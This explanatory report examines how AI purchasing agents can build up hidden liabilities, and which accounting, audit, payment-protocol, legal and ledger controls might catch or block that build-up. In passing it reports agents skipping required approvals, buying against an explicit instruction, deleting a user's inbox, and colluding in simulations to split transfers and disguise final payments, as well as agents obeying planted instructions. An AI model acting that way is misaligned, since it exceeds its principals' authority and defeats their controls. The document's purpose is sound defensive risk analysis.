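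C loses $30 million when A fails, though its managers, who know that A owes them $20 million, might expect to lose at most that amount. Only $8 million of the loss comes directly from A, and the other $22 million comes through B. To predict the loss, C would have to know how much A owed B and how much money both firms had.

Debts can also run in a circle. If C owed money to A, A's payments would depend on C's, which would depend on A's. Eisenberg and Noe proved that even then a consistent set of payments always exists, and that it is unique under mild conditions. Someone who knew every debt and every firm's resources could therefore work out who would default and how much each creditor would get.

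The basic model treats all debts as due at the same time. In a thesis, Kusnetsov extended it to debts with different due dates and showed that the basic model can underestimate the risk. A firm may have enough money coming next year but still be unable to pay a supplier today. The basic model also leaves out the cost of bankruptcy and the fall in prices when creditors all sell the same assets, as Archegos's brokers had to.

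## Would a firm's own controls notice the build-up?

A firm could add up its own contracts, but whether it would notice a build-up depends on its controls, and most companies designed theirs around employees, invoices and payments.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is allowed to sign service contracts with approved suppliers for up to $1,000 a month. On March 3, it signs a two-year contract for printer maintenance at $500 a month, starting on April 1. The contract includes an unlimited indemnity. The company now owes $12,000 in fees over two years, plus whatever the indemnity might cost.

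### One contract, from signature to filing

The only check before the agent commits the company is done by software, which compares the supplier and the monthly price with the agent's permissions. Both pass. The software does not check the $12,000 total unless someone has set a limit on the full value of a contract, and it cannot assess an indemnity.

Card and budget caps apply only at the time of payment, so they don't stop an agent from signing contracts. The supplier makes its first charge on April 30, eight weeks after the agent signed. A cap of $5,000 a month on the agent's card would cover the charges from ten contracts like this one. If the agent signed an eleventh, the card would decline the charge, but the company would still owe the money.

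If the supplier sends invoices instead, accounts staff or their software compare each one with the purchase order and a record that the goods or services arrived. This check, called a three-way match, works well against overcharging and undelivered goods. It would also catch many of the duplicate orders that follow a lost confirmation, because the second invoice would have no purchase order to match, but by then the supplier would already have shipped the second batch.

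The printer invoice passes the match because the order and the bill both show $500. An agent that accepts terms on a website may create no purchase order, but the unmatched invoice at least prompts someone to ask about it. The match is weakest if the same agent places the order and records the delivery.

Many companies also keep a contract register, a list of signed contracts with their values, end dates and cancellation deadlines. A manager could find the whole $12,000 there. But the register contains only what someone files, and it may have no field for indemnities. A legal department that files a few contracts a day by hand could not keep up with a fleet of agents that signed hundreds.

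The agent's activity log is much faster. It records the signing on March 3 and may include the full text of the contract. But nobody has a reason to open it that day, and the entry doesn't show what the terms the agent accepted might cost.

### Why the accounts are late

At the end of March, the company's accounts show nothing for the printer contract. At the end of April, they show the $500 the company owes for maintenance already received. Both figures are correct under the usual accounting rules.

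Most countries outside the United States use accounting rules written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37) generally excludes executory contracts, which neither side has performed or both have performed to an equal extent. On March 31, the company owes $12,000 in future fees, but the supplier owes it two years of maintenance, so recording only the fees would make the company look poorer than it is. A company records an ordinary debt to a supplier once it has received the goods or services.

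This delay can hide much of a build-up. In the earlier example, a firm's 200 agents made $400,000 of commitments a day, and each commitment stayed open for 90 days. Suppose these are orders for goods that arrive after 60 days, and the firm pays 30 days after delivery.

| Days since the agents started | Open commitments | Recorded as liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $12 million | $0 |
| 60 | $24 million | $0 |
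| 90 | $36 million | $12 million |

After day 90, both figures level off, and two-thirds of the commitments are still not recorded as liabilities. A report of open purchase orders would show the full $36 million from the start, if every order went through the purchasing system and someone ran the report.

IAS 37 makes an exception for onerous contracts, where the unavoidable cost is greater than the benefit the company expects. The company must record a provision for these contracts, which is a liability of uncertain timing or amount. In the earlier breakdown of the $36 million, the orders that the firm could cancel for free would create no obligation. The firm would record a provision of about $6 million for the goods and services it did not need, the same as its loss in normal conditions. It would not record the $14.5 million loss in bad conditions, and it would record the $6 million only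 if someone told the accountants that the firm did not need what its agents had ordered.

Contingent obligations depend even more on someone reporting them. A company records a provision if it has a present obligation, will more likely than not have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. If payment is less likely, the company describes the obligation in the notes to its accounts. If the chance of payment is remote, the company need not mention the obligation at all. A single indemnity with a 1% chance of a claim would probably go unmentioned.

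However, the rules require companies to consider many small promises together. Suppose the 90,000 refund promises in the earlier example were product warranties. A claim on any one is unlikely, but the IASB's standard requires the firm to judge them as a class and record the expected cost, which is $360,000.

The provision would still be $360,000 even if a shared cause could raise the cost to $8.3 million in a bad quarter, though the notes should indicate how uncertain the amount is. The company can group its promises only if it knows about them. A manufacturer knows it sells warranties, but it may not know its purchasing agents have been giving indemnities.

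American rules are broadly similar. A company records a contingent loss if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, and discloses one that is at least reasonably possible. American accountants usually take "probable" to mean a higher likelihood than "more likely than not". The American rules have no general provision for onerous contracts, although companies must record losses on firm commitments to buy inventory. The rules are stricter about many guarantees and indemnities, for which a company must disclose the most it could have to pay, or that there is no limit, even if payment is unlikely. This requirement would cover some of the promises that IAS 37 lets a company leave out, if they are large enough to matter and the accountants know about them.

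The IASB has proposed changes to IAS 37, but IASB (2026) records that it was still discussing them on November 18, 2026.

### What auditors look for

Auditors know that companies are more likely to leave debts out of their accounts than to invent them, so they search for unrecorded liabilities. For a year that ends on December 31, an auditor typically checks whether each payment made in January and February, and each unpaid invoice, was for something the company had received by the end of December. If it was, and the accounts leave it out, the debt is an unrecorded liability. Auditors may also ask suppliers what the company owes them. They read board minutes and important contracts, ask the company's lawyers about claims, and have managers sign a statement that they have disclosed every liability they know of.

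An auditor who followed the printer contract would find that the company paid $500 in January for December's maintenance and that the accounts correctly included it. The indemnity would have produced no payment, invoice or lawsuit. The lawyers would have nothing to report, and the managers could honestly sign the statement.

Auditors concentrate on errors large enough to influence someone who reads the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets this threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, or $2 million for a firm that earns $40 million. The $36 million of open commitments is eighteen times that, but an auditor who examined only payments above $50,000 would not look at any of the $400 orders. But auditors also compare each year's totals with the previous year's, and they would probably ask about $12 million of new debts to suppliers.

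A random sample of contracts could reveal terms that the totals do not. If a share of the contracts contain an indemnity, then:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share)^(sample size)**

If 1% of the firm's 90,000 contracts contain an unauthorized commitment, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The larger sample would contain about three, so the auditor could estimate that the firm had roughly 900 in total. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare terms. If only nine of the contracts had an unlimited indemnity, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including one, though a single such indemnity could cost more than all the other commitments.

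Samples also go out of date. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, criticized institutions for relying on samples and one-time checks to test AI systems whose behavior changes. If a vendor updated its model in May, a sample of contracts from March would not show how the agents behaved after the update.

### The four cases

The table applies these controls to the four kinds of unauthorized commitment described at the start. Its verdicts are inferred from how the controls work and assume that staff use them properly.

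| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $45,000 order with a $10,000 limit | Caught before | The purchasing system compares the two numbers before it sends the order |
| Fifty orders within their limits that together exceed the firm's tolerance | Caught after | No check adds up the orders as agents place them, but the total emerges from order reports, invoices and accounts |
| A service contract with an approved price and an unlimited indemnity | Probably missed | The automatic checks cover only the price, and the indemnity produces no invoice or payment until someone makes a claim |
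| An order that relies on a limit the principal has since reduced | Caught after | The agent checked the old limit, but the invoice exceeds the new one |

The first conclusion depends on where the limit is set. If it is only in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it, as some models did in Liu's negotiations when they skipped a required approval. A purchasing system that blocks any order over the limit is much safer.

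Catching the fifty orders after they went out could still be too late. If the suppliers shipped within a week, a month-end report would arrive after the firm had lost its right to cancel. Many American state and local governments avoid this delay by setting money aside in the budget when they place an order, instead of when they pay for it, a practice known as encumbrance accounting. A company that did this across all its agents would catch the fifty orders before they went out, but not fifty price guarantees, because those have no purchase price to set aside.

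The conclusion about the outdated limit assumes that the principal has corrected the limit. If nobody noticed it was wrong, the firm would probably miss the overspending unless someone thought the invoice looked too high.

### What banks have managed in ten years

Large banks have worked on a harder version of this problem for more than a decade. In the 2008 financial crisis, many of them could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose across all their divisions. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with BCBS 239, a set of principles for combining risk data. Among other things, the principles require banks to produce complete, accurate and timely figures. The largest banks had three years to comply.

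In *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, Kutler (2026) reports that only 2 of 31 globally important banks complied fully in the Basel Committee's latest count, from 2023. No single principle was fully in place at all 31. The banks' average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by just 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2024) notes that fewer banks complied fully in 2022 than in 2019. Average ratings for timeliness fell, while those for completeness hardly changed.

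The Basel Committee has not published a newer count, but its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes two continuing difficulties. Banks struggle to trace figures to their origin through old and scattered computer systems, and some still cannot produce accurate, complete reports at short notice, particularly in a crisis. A manager who suddenly needed the total of all open commitments made by a company's agents would be asking for this kind of report.

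A bank that falls slightly short on one principle does not comply fully, so the 29 banks may still have had some idea of their exposure. The largest banks also have to combine data from subsidiaries in many countries. A company whose agents all order through one purchasing system has a much easier task, but it is under less pressure to do it. The European Central Bank has made this work a priority and can escalate its measures against banks that lag behind, whereas no supervisor checks whether a furniture maker can total its purchase orders. The Basel Committee suggests that banks practice producing unscheduled reports in calm periods. A company could do the same by asking its staff for the total of its agents' commitments by the end of the day.

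### Do companies know what their agents are doing?

A company cannot add up its agents' commitments if it does not know which agents it has. The best recent figures on oversight come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions, and 80% of them had deployed agents. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. Under such rules, each action can be within its limit while the total exceeds what the firm authorized.

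For now, few of these firms use agents in ways that would let payments build up. No more than 9% used agents to make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. More firms use agents to automate communication with customers, with 16% already doing so and 34% either doing so or planning to. Air Canada's chatbot had this kind of role and no power to pay anyone, but its false statement still cost the airline money.

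Ninety-four percent of the firms had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. The regulators present these results as evidence about the firms that took part, so the results may not describe the whole industry.

APRA looked more closely at a group of large Australian institutions in late 2025. It found that they had not yet adjusted their identity and access systems for AI agents, and that few monitored their AI continuously. Many internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially where agents acted on their own, and their checks often lagged behind its introduction. APRA now expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses. It gives no counts, but its findings are probably more reliable than questionnaire answers because supervisors examined the institutions' practices.

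Industry surveys cover more kinds of company and are less reassuring. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by The Paypers, 82% of companies had AI agents they did not know about. When an agent exceeded its defined scope, 38% of companies required human approval and 24% required a log entry, but only 11% blocked the action automatically. SecurityBrief UK reports that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent that nobody has retired may still have its permissions, so it could keep renewing contracts for a project that ended months ago.

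The market-research company IDC (2026) found that 35% of security leaders could not shut down a rogue agent. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents. Okta sells identity and access management software, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Both polls also ask mainly about security, and a company might know every agent that can read its customer data without keeping a total of the commitments its purchasing agents have made.

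### Could a firm simply read the logs?

Agents can leave much better records than people do. A salesperson may promise a refund over the phone or in a side letter (a private agreement that never reaches the accounts department). Auditors have struggled with such promises for decades. An agent that negotiates in writing produces text that software can search. Anthropic could count and total every deal in Project Deal because the agents closed them all on one chat system.

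The advantage grows with the number of contracts. A lawyer who needed 20 minutes to check each of the firm's 90,000 contracts for indemnities would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. A language model could read them all in far less time and list the indemnities, their limits and the events that trigger them. A firm that kept every contract could therefore total its agents' commitments more easily than its employees' promises.

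Many companies' records are not yet that good. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organizations let agents act through shared accounts and 31% let them act under an employee's identity, with some doing both. Most could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The firm owes the money either way, but poor records make it harder to find and stop the agent responsible.

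IDC warns that agents can act and delegate without leaving the paper trail that compliance staff rely on. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that after two incidents in early 2026, including one where an agent deleted its user's inbox, it was hard to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. The records were thin, and an agent may behave differently if someone reruns the same task.

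Even a complete log may not identify which entries are commitments. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an insurance agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The log would show the offer as one email among thousands, and software could count it only if it could detect that the email committed the company to pay.

Logs can also miss duplicate orders, as described earlier. Suppliers' monthly statements would show many of those, as well as purchases by agents that the company did not know it had. The statements would not show the indemnities, because they list only what the company already owes.

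## Would anyone outside the firm notice, and could the losses spread?

If a firm's own controls miss a build-up of liabilities, someone outside the firm might notice it. Several outsiders handle part of an agent's deal, but each usually sees only the part it needs for its own business. The table shows what each would probably see of the printer-maintenance contract, which has a $500 monthly fee and an unlimited indemnity. The entries are inferences from what each outsider normally handles.

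| Outsider | What it would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The printer supplier | The whole contract | The firm's contracts with everyone else |
| The card network or bank | A $500 payment each month | The remaining fees and the indemnity |
| The company that provides the AI model | The text the agent read and wrote | Often whether the deal went through and is still in force |
| A financial supervisor | Probably nothing, because printer maintenance is ordinary commerce | The contract and any others like it |

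The AI provider may be in the best position to notice many firms making the same mistake. If its model misread renewal clauses for thousands of customers, the evidence would be in text that passed through its servers. But the provider would have to look for it, and its agreements with customers might not allow that. If a firm ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the provider would not see that text. Reed and colleagues add that developers do not know how firms will use their models.

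A few outsiders combine information from many suppliers. Trade credit insurers, which cover suppliers against customers who fail to pay, can see how much one buyer owes several suppliers. Credit bureaus collect records of late payments. Both could notice a firm that was buying too much or paying late, but neither would normally learn about an indemnity that had not yet cost anything.

### How Google's payment protocol records an authorization

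New payment systems could give outsiders better evidence of what an agent was allowed to do. One is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy ten chairs for less than $2,000 while she is away. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

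1. The agent turns her request into two draft authorizations, called open mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy, and the payment mandate limits what it may pay.
2. An approval screen shows her the limits, and she signs both mandates. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model. The mandates name the agent's digital key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The agent chooses the chairs, and the merchant signs a record of the exact order.
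4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate for that order. Each contains a code computed from the merchant's record, which would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The company that holds the manager's payment details checks the payment against her limits. If it passes, the company gives the agent a credential to pay with.
6. The merchant checks the order against the limits in the checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and takes the payment.
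7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager is present, she approves the exact order instead of setting limits in advance. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what she and each company saw.

These checks should stop an agent from spending $3,000 on the chairs or buying a sofa instead, but they apply to one purchase at a time. An agent may not reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. A firm's agents could still make fifty purchases under fifty valid mandates, and none of the seven steps adds them up. The company that holds the payment details could add them up if every purchase went through it. Each merchant receives only the mandate for its own sale, so it couldn't calculate the total. To protect privacy, the agent also shows each company only the limits it needs for its own check.

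Contract terms are harder to check than prices. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limits, but only ones that ordinary software with fixed rules can check. Such software can easily check a $2,000 limit, but it could apply a ban on unlimited indemnities only if merchants labeled their indemnities in a form it could read. Version 0.2 of AP2 also does not cover agents that pass their authority to other agents.

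### Accurate records that do not connect

Accurate records may still fail to settle a dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI provider has one of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records are correct, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set.

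This could happen if the user had given the agent access to the store account weeks earlier. The store would see that the access was still valid, but it wouldn't see today's instruction, which would stay with the AI provider. Luitel argues that records should link the user, the agent and the task, and that this link should follow the transaction from one company to the next. Each task would also need its own limits, a check before every action, and records that nobody could alter undetected. He acknowledges that payment systems have begun to combine these measures.

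AP2 would prevent the shirt purchase if the retailer insisted on a mandate, because the user never approved one. But the agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent wrote "buy a shirt for less than $30" and the user approved this without reading it, every later check would pass and the records would show that the user had consented. Luitel proposes that the AI provider also keep the original request, which would at least make the mistake visible afterwards.

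### The AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051, 2026), would require companies that offer agents to keep better records. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day. It was pending there that month, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

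The bill is mainly about consumers and competition. Large online platforms would have to let a user's chosen agent shop and manage accounts on the same terms as the user. A U.S. Senate discussion draft from June applied this to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. Their agents would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and record their actions in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for proving that a user had given an agent limited authority, and for withdrawing that authority.

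Fast withdrawal could help in cases like the Gradient Institute's example, where a corrected spending limit never reached the agent. The June draft would also have barred agents from passing their authority to another company's system without the user's specific permission, which would have closed off one way for commitments to multiply.

But the bill covers consumers on large platforms, so it would do little about a firm's purchasing agent that agrees to a printer contract by email. Under the June draft, the user could ask for the records, but nobody would have to total them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and AI providers should divide the losses from an unauthorized purchase. Luitel adds that the bill does not expressly require records that can be linked across companies' systems.

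### What supervisors are watching

Financial supervisors have paid more attention to AI agents in the past two years, but mainly to their use in trading, payments and banking. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes a 2025 Bank of England warning that autonomous trading models might learn to profit from market stress and take actions that make it more likely.

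The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole British financial system. In March 2026, it expected the risks from advanced AI to increase, "potentially rapidly," and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In April, the Bank told Parliament that it was running simulations and rejected a charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move.

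By November, the Bank of England was also concerned about how agents behave in groups. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and many agents acting together, and warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments too fast for firms and regulators to react, even if each agent worked as intended. Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents caused a similar problem inside one firm. For now, though, the committee considers agents' use in systemically important financial functions to be limited.

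The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, has concentrated on what financial firms should do. In June 2026, it proposed 12 practices, including board oversight, human oversight and bringing AI under firms' ordinary risk management, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). In October, it called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). To catch a build-up, the triggers would have to depend on the running total of commitments as well as the size of each deal.

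Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve every action an agent takes. In the United States, banking agencies updated their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 but left agents out, Better Markets notes. The agencies called the technology "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised to ask for information about it later.

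None of these measures would require a furniture maker to tell anyone what its agents had signed. A bank that lent to the furniture maker would have reason to ask, but it would probably rely on the company's accounts, which leave out most future fees and many indemnities.

### What would make the losses systemic?

Even a large hidden liability may hurt only the firm that has it. Losses from agents' commitments would be more likely to threaten a whole system if they were large compared with firms' capital, hit many principals at once, and spread from firm to firm through unpaid debts, and if there was little time to cancel or renegotiate the commitments.

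The firm with $36 million of open commitments would lose $14.5 million in the bad conditions described earlier. With $100 million of capital, it could absorb the loss and still pay its suppliers, but with only $10 million it would fail and its creditors would lose money too. Part of the firm's loss would also be someone else's gain. When an agent overpays for a service, the supplier receives the extra money, so the economy as a whole loses less than the buyer does.

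Spreading deals over many suppliers limits the damage from a single failure. If a buyer failed while owing $10,000 to each of 1,000 suppliers, and none of them recovered anything, few would go bankrupt. But if a common shock made 500 such buyers fail together, and they all owed money to the same suppliers, each supplier would lose $5 million. Suppliers could then default on their own debts, causing a chain of defaults.

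A fault in a widely used model could be such a shock. Better Markets cites a late-2024 survey of British financial firms in which the top three model providers had a combined share of more than 40%, and the top three cloud providers had nearly three-quarters. Agents that share a provider will not necessarily all make the same mistake.

Ordinary business debts usually leave time to react. A buyer may have 30 days or more to pay, and a supplier may prefer late payment to a bankrupt customer. Banks can have much less time. When depositors lost confidence in Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, they withdrew about $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw roughly $100 billion more the next morning. Better Markets imagines companies' treasury agents, built on similar models, starting such a run within seconds. No run started by agents is known to have happened. The agents would also be demanding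 money the bank already owed, not making new commitments, but their speed could leave the bank no time to arrange a loan or sell assets in an orderly way.

### How current use compares

The best current figures measure how many firms use agents and how autonomous those agents are, but not how much money they commit. In the Bank of England and FCA survey described earlier, few firms used agents for payments or trades, or expected to within a year. Business Quarter adds that 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, a step below broad autonomy. These figures count a bank with one agent the same as a bank with a thousand, and they exclude companies outside finance.

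The known sums are tiny compared with a systemic loss. Agents in Project Deal traded goods worth just over $4,000, and the largest runaway bill was about $50,000. If 1,000 firms each lost $14.5 million, the total would be $14.5 billion. Archegos's brokers lost about $10 billion in 2021 without bringing down the financial system, but those losses fell on large banks. The same amount could do more harm to small suppliers with little capital.

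Any estimate of agent commerce would also have to separate purchases that agents make from those they only recommend. If a person approves each payment, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, the total may show how popular shopping agents are, but it is a poor measure of commitments that nobody reviewed.

### The case against a systemic loss, and the reply

There are good reasons to doubt that agents' purchases could cause widespread losses. Most consumer purchases are small, and a $5,000 card limit caps the total charged, however many purchases an agent makes. Consumers can also return many unwanted goods, and in the European Union they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

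Some financial firms have defended themselves by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts, Business Quarter reports. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent can't become a trading partner in regulated finance until someone has opened an account, passed identity and money-laundering checks, obtained permissions and settled who is liable.

Suppliers can also refuse to ship more goods to a customer who has not paid. Small losses will probably come before large ones. A firm that receives an unexpected $50,000 bill has a strong reason to set limits before its agents can lose $50 million, and other firms can learn from its mistake.

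These protections work better for payments than for business contracts. A supplier's credit limit covers only what the buyer owes that supplier. If 1,000 suppliers each allowed a firm $36,000 of credit, its agents could build up $36 million of debt without exceeding any supplier's limit. The right to withdraw from an online purchase generally protects only consumers, so a business usually has to rely on its contract to cancel. A bank can block an agent from an account, but the agent may need only an email address to accept a two-year contract.

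The checks in regulated finance do not apply to most ordinary suppliers. Gong notes that they are also missing from decentralized finance, where people trade through programs on public blockchains. Software there can often transact through a digital wallet without opening a bank account. Gong expects agents to trade with one another in decentralized finance first.

Firms can learn from small losses only if they see them. A runaway cloud bill arrives quickly, but an agent could accept hundreds of indemnities before the first claim. If many firms used the same agent, they could all accept the same bad clause before then. The reply is therefore strongest for a single firm, which could suffer a large loss even if its card limits and its bank's checks all worked. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because the clause would also have to trigger claims at many firms at once and leave them owing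 more than they could pay or renegotiate in time.

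## Which controls could stop the build-up before the commitments are made?

By the time a monthly report shows that a firm's agents have committed it to too much, the firm already owes the money. To prevent the build-up, a control must track the running total and be able to block the next commitment. Mohammadi describes fifty purchasing agents that each kept to their own limit, and proposes a shared ledger to do both.

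### A shared ledger

The ledger limits what the firm could lose, which is usually less than what its agents spend. Each proposed deal goes through four steps:

1. Software that the agent cannot change identifies the type of deal and estimates how much the firm would lose after canceling, returning or recovering what it could. This cautious estimate is the deal's charge.
2. The ledger checks the charge against three limits: the agent's own, that of the group of agents it works with, and the whole firm's.
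3. If the charge fits within all three, the ledger reserves that amount and the agent may go ahead. If not, the ledger refuses the deal or refers it to a person.
4. If the deal goes through, the reserved amount becomes committed exposure. If the deal falls through or the firm later reverses it, the ledger releases the charge.

A deal fits within a limit if:

**reserved + committed + new charge ≤ limit**

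In Mohammadi's simulation, the charge is 52% of an order's price, because the firm would lose no more than that on 95% of orders. A typical $15,000 order therefore has a charge of $7,800, so a $250,000 limit allows 32 of them. The average loss is only 25% of the price, so the firm would lose about $120,000 on those 32 orders.

To limit the total value of open commitments, the ledger must also hold each charge until the obligation ends. Mohammadi's budget renews after a set period, such as a trading day. That suits limiting a sudden rush of orders, but many commitments stay open for months. In the earlier example, a firm's 200 agents made $400,000 of commitments a day. A $500,000 limit that renewed every morning would never block one, even if the ledger charged them at full value, and open commitments would still reach $36 million.

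### Why the check and the reservation must be one step

Suppose a firm has used $200,000 of its $250,000 limit, and two agents are each about to sign a contract with a charge of $50,000. The table shows what can happen if the ledger checks the limit and reserves the money a moment later.

| Order of events | Separate steps | One step |
|---|---|---|
| First | Agent A sees $50,000 free | Agent A finds $50,000 free and reserves it |
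| Second | Agent B sees the same $50,000 free | Agent B finds nothing free, and the ledger refuses its contract |
| Third | Agent A reserves $50,000 | |
| Fourth | Agent B reserves $50,000 | |
| **Total exposure** | **$300,000** | **$250,000** |

The ledger might not even show the extra $50,000. If each agent's software added its own charge to the $200,000 it had read, both would record a total of $250,000. Khan's agents overspent a shared budget through the same kind of error.

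### How the ledger performed in tests

Mohammadi compared the ledger with other controls in a simulated rush of orders.

| Control | Average exposure, as a multiple of the firm's tolerance |
|---|---|
| Limits on each order | 2.4 |
| Automatic halt when losses reach the tolerance, with instant data | 1.03 |
| The same halt with delayed data | 2.2 |
| Shared ledger | 0.48 |

The delay in the third row was as long as the rush, so most orders had gone out before the halt took effect. The ledger kept exposure within the tolerance in all 300 runs, and average exposure stayed near 0.48 for fleets of ten to a thousand agents.

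The ledger also limited agents that worked together to split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. Limits on each order let the whole sum through, but the ledger stopped the transfers at a total of $459,000, however small the pieces were. Adding a cap on each agent's share of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

The ledger's perfect record is partly due to the simulation supplying it with accurate charges. When Mohammadi halved the charges, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, exposure exceeded it in 77%. The ledger also failed often when the rush made orders harder to reverse, as described earlier. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the ledger reacted almost at once. With a delay of a tenth of the rush's length, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of a fifth, the higher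 charges made no difference.

The simulation did not test refunds, and Mohammadi has not tried the ledger in a real purchasing system. Some evidence supports the assumption that one trigger can prompt many agents to act. Mohammadi examined 38,452 records of agents' work from two public tests. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. A planted instruction is a more direct trigger than a price alert, so the 84% figure may overstate how often purchasing agents would act together.

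### Rolling ceilings

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes a simpler control for agents that deal with customers. It combines a limit on each action with a ceiling on the total over a recent period:

**sum of v(a) for all actions a between t − Δ and t ≤ K**

Here v(a) is the value of an action, t is the present, Δ is the length of the period and K is the ceiling. A refund agent with a limit of $50 per refund and a ceiling of $1,000 a day could give twenty $50 refunds a day. If it exceeded the ceiling, it would have to stop acting alone until the firm had reviewed it. People outside the team that built the agent would set both limits. The paper also recommends tracking the total across agents that share a model, since one update could change them all.

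A cap on the face value of orders does not require anyone to estimate losses, but it treats orders the firm can cancel the same as orders it cannot. When Mohammadi simulated a mix of refundable and final orders, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much business as an equally safe cap on face value. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the orders became more alike.

A rolling ceiling also stops counting a commitment once the period has passed, even if the commitment is still open. A 90-day period would count the whole $36 million if every commitment lasted 90 days. It would miss most of the total in the other version of that example, where the largest contracts stayed open for 810 days. The ceiling is therefore better at stopping a runaway agent than at limiting long-term obligations. The people who proposed it have not tested it, even in a simulation.

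### The rule for American brokers

For 15 years, American stockbrokers have had to check orders before sending them to the market. SEC Rule 15c3-5, published in the Federal Register as *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. The limits apply to a customer's or broker's total as well as to single orders. According to the official text on GovInfo, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

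The best evidence on the rule's effects concerns market quality. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied the final provision, which took effect in November 2011. Checking every order beforehand slowed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, so some firms lost their business. Other traders could then update their prices before faster rivals took advantage of the old ones, and trading costs fell.

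This does not show how many runaway positions the rule prevented. Those would be hard to count because a blocked order causes no loss. The rule did not stop Knight Capital, whose software ran out of control nine months after the final provision took effect. But Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically, so its case is better evidence about compliance than about whether such limits work. Citigroup's fixed limits in London, which the American rule does not cover, blocked $248 billion of one mistaken order.

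Compliance with the SEC's market access rule has remained a problem. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, Bashur and Eckert (2021) put the fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million and complained that firms had to piece together the rule's requirements from enforcement cases. In 2022, *Market Access Rule*, a set of findings from FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, criticized unreasonable daily totals and firms that relied on suppliers' controls they did not understand. In 2026, FINRA was still finding firms without reasonable limits on orders, credit and capital.

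A purchasing department would find the rule harder to apply than a broker does. A broker's orders pass through a few electronic gateways, and most shares have a public price. A purchasing agent may be able to accept a contract by email, and that contract may include an indemnity that nobody has priced.

### What a firm cannot do alone

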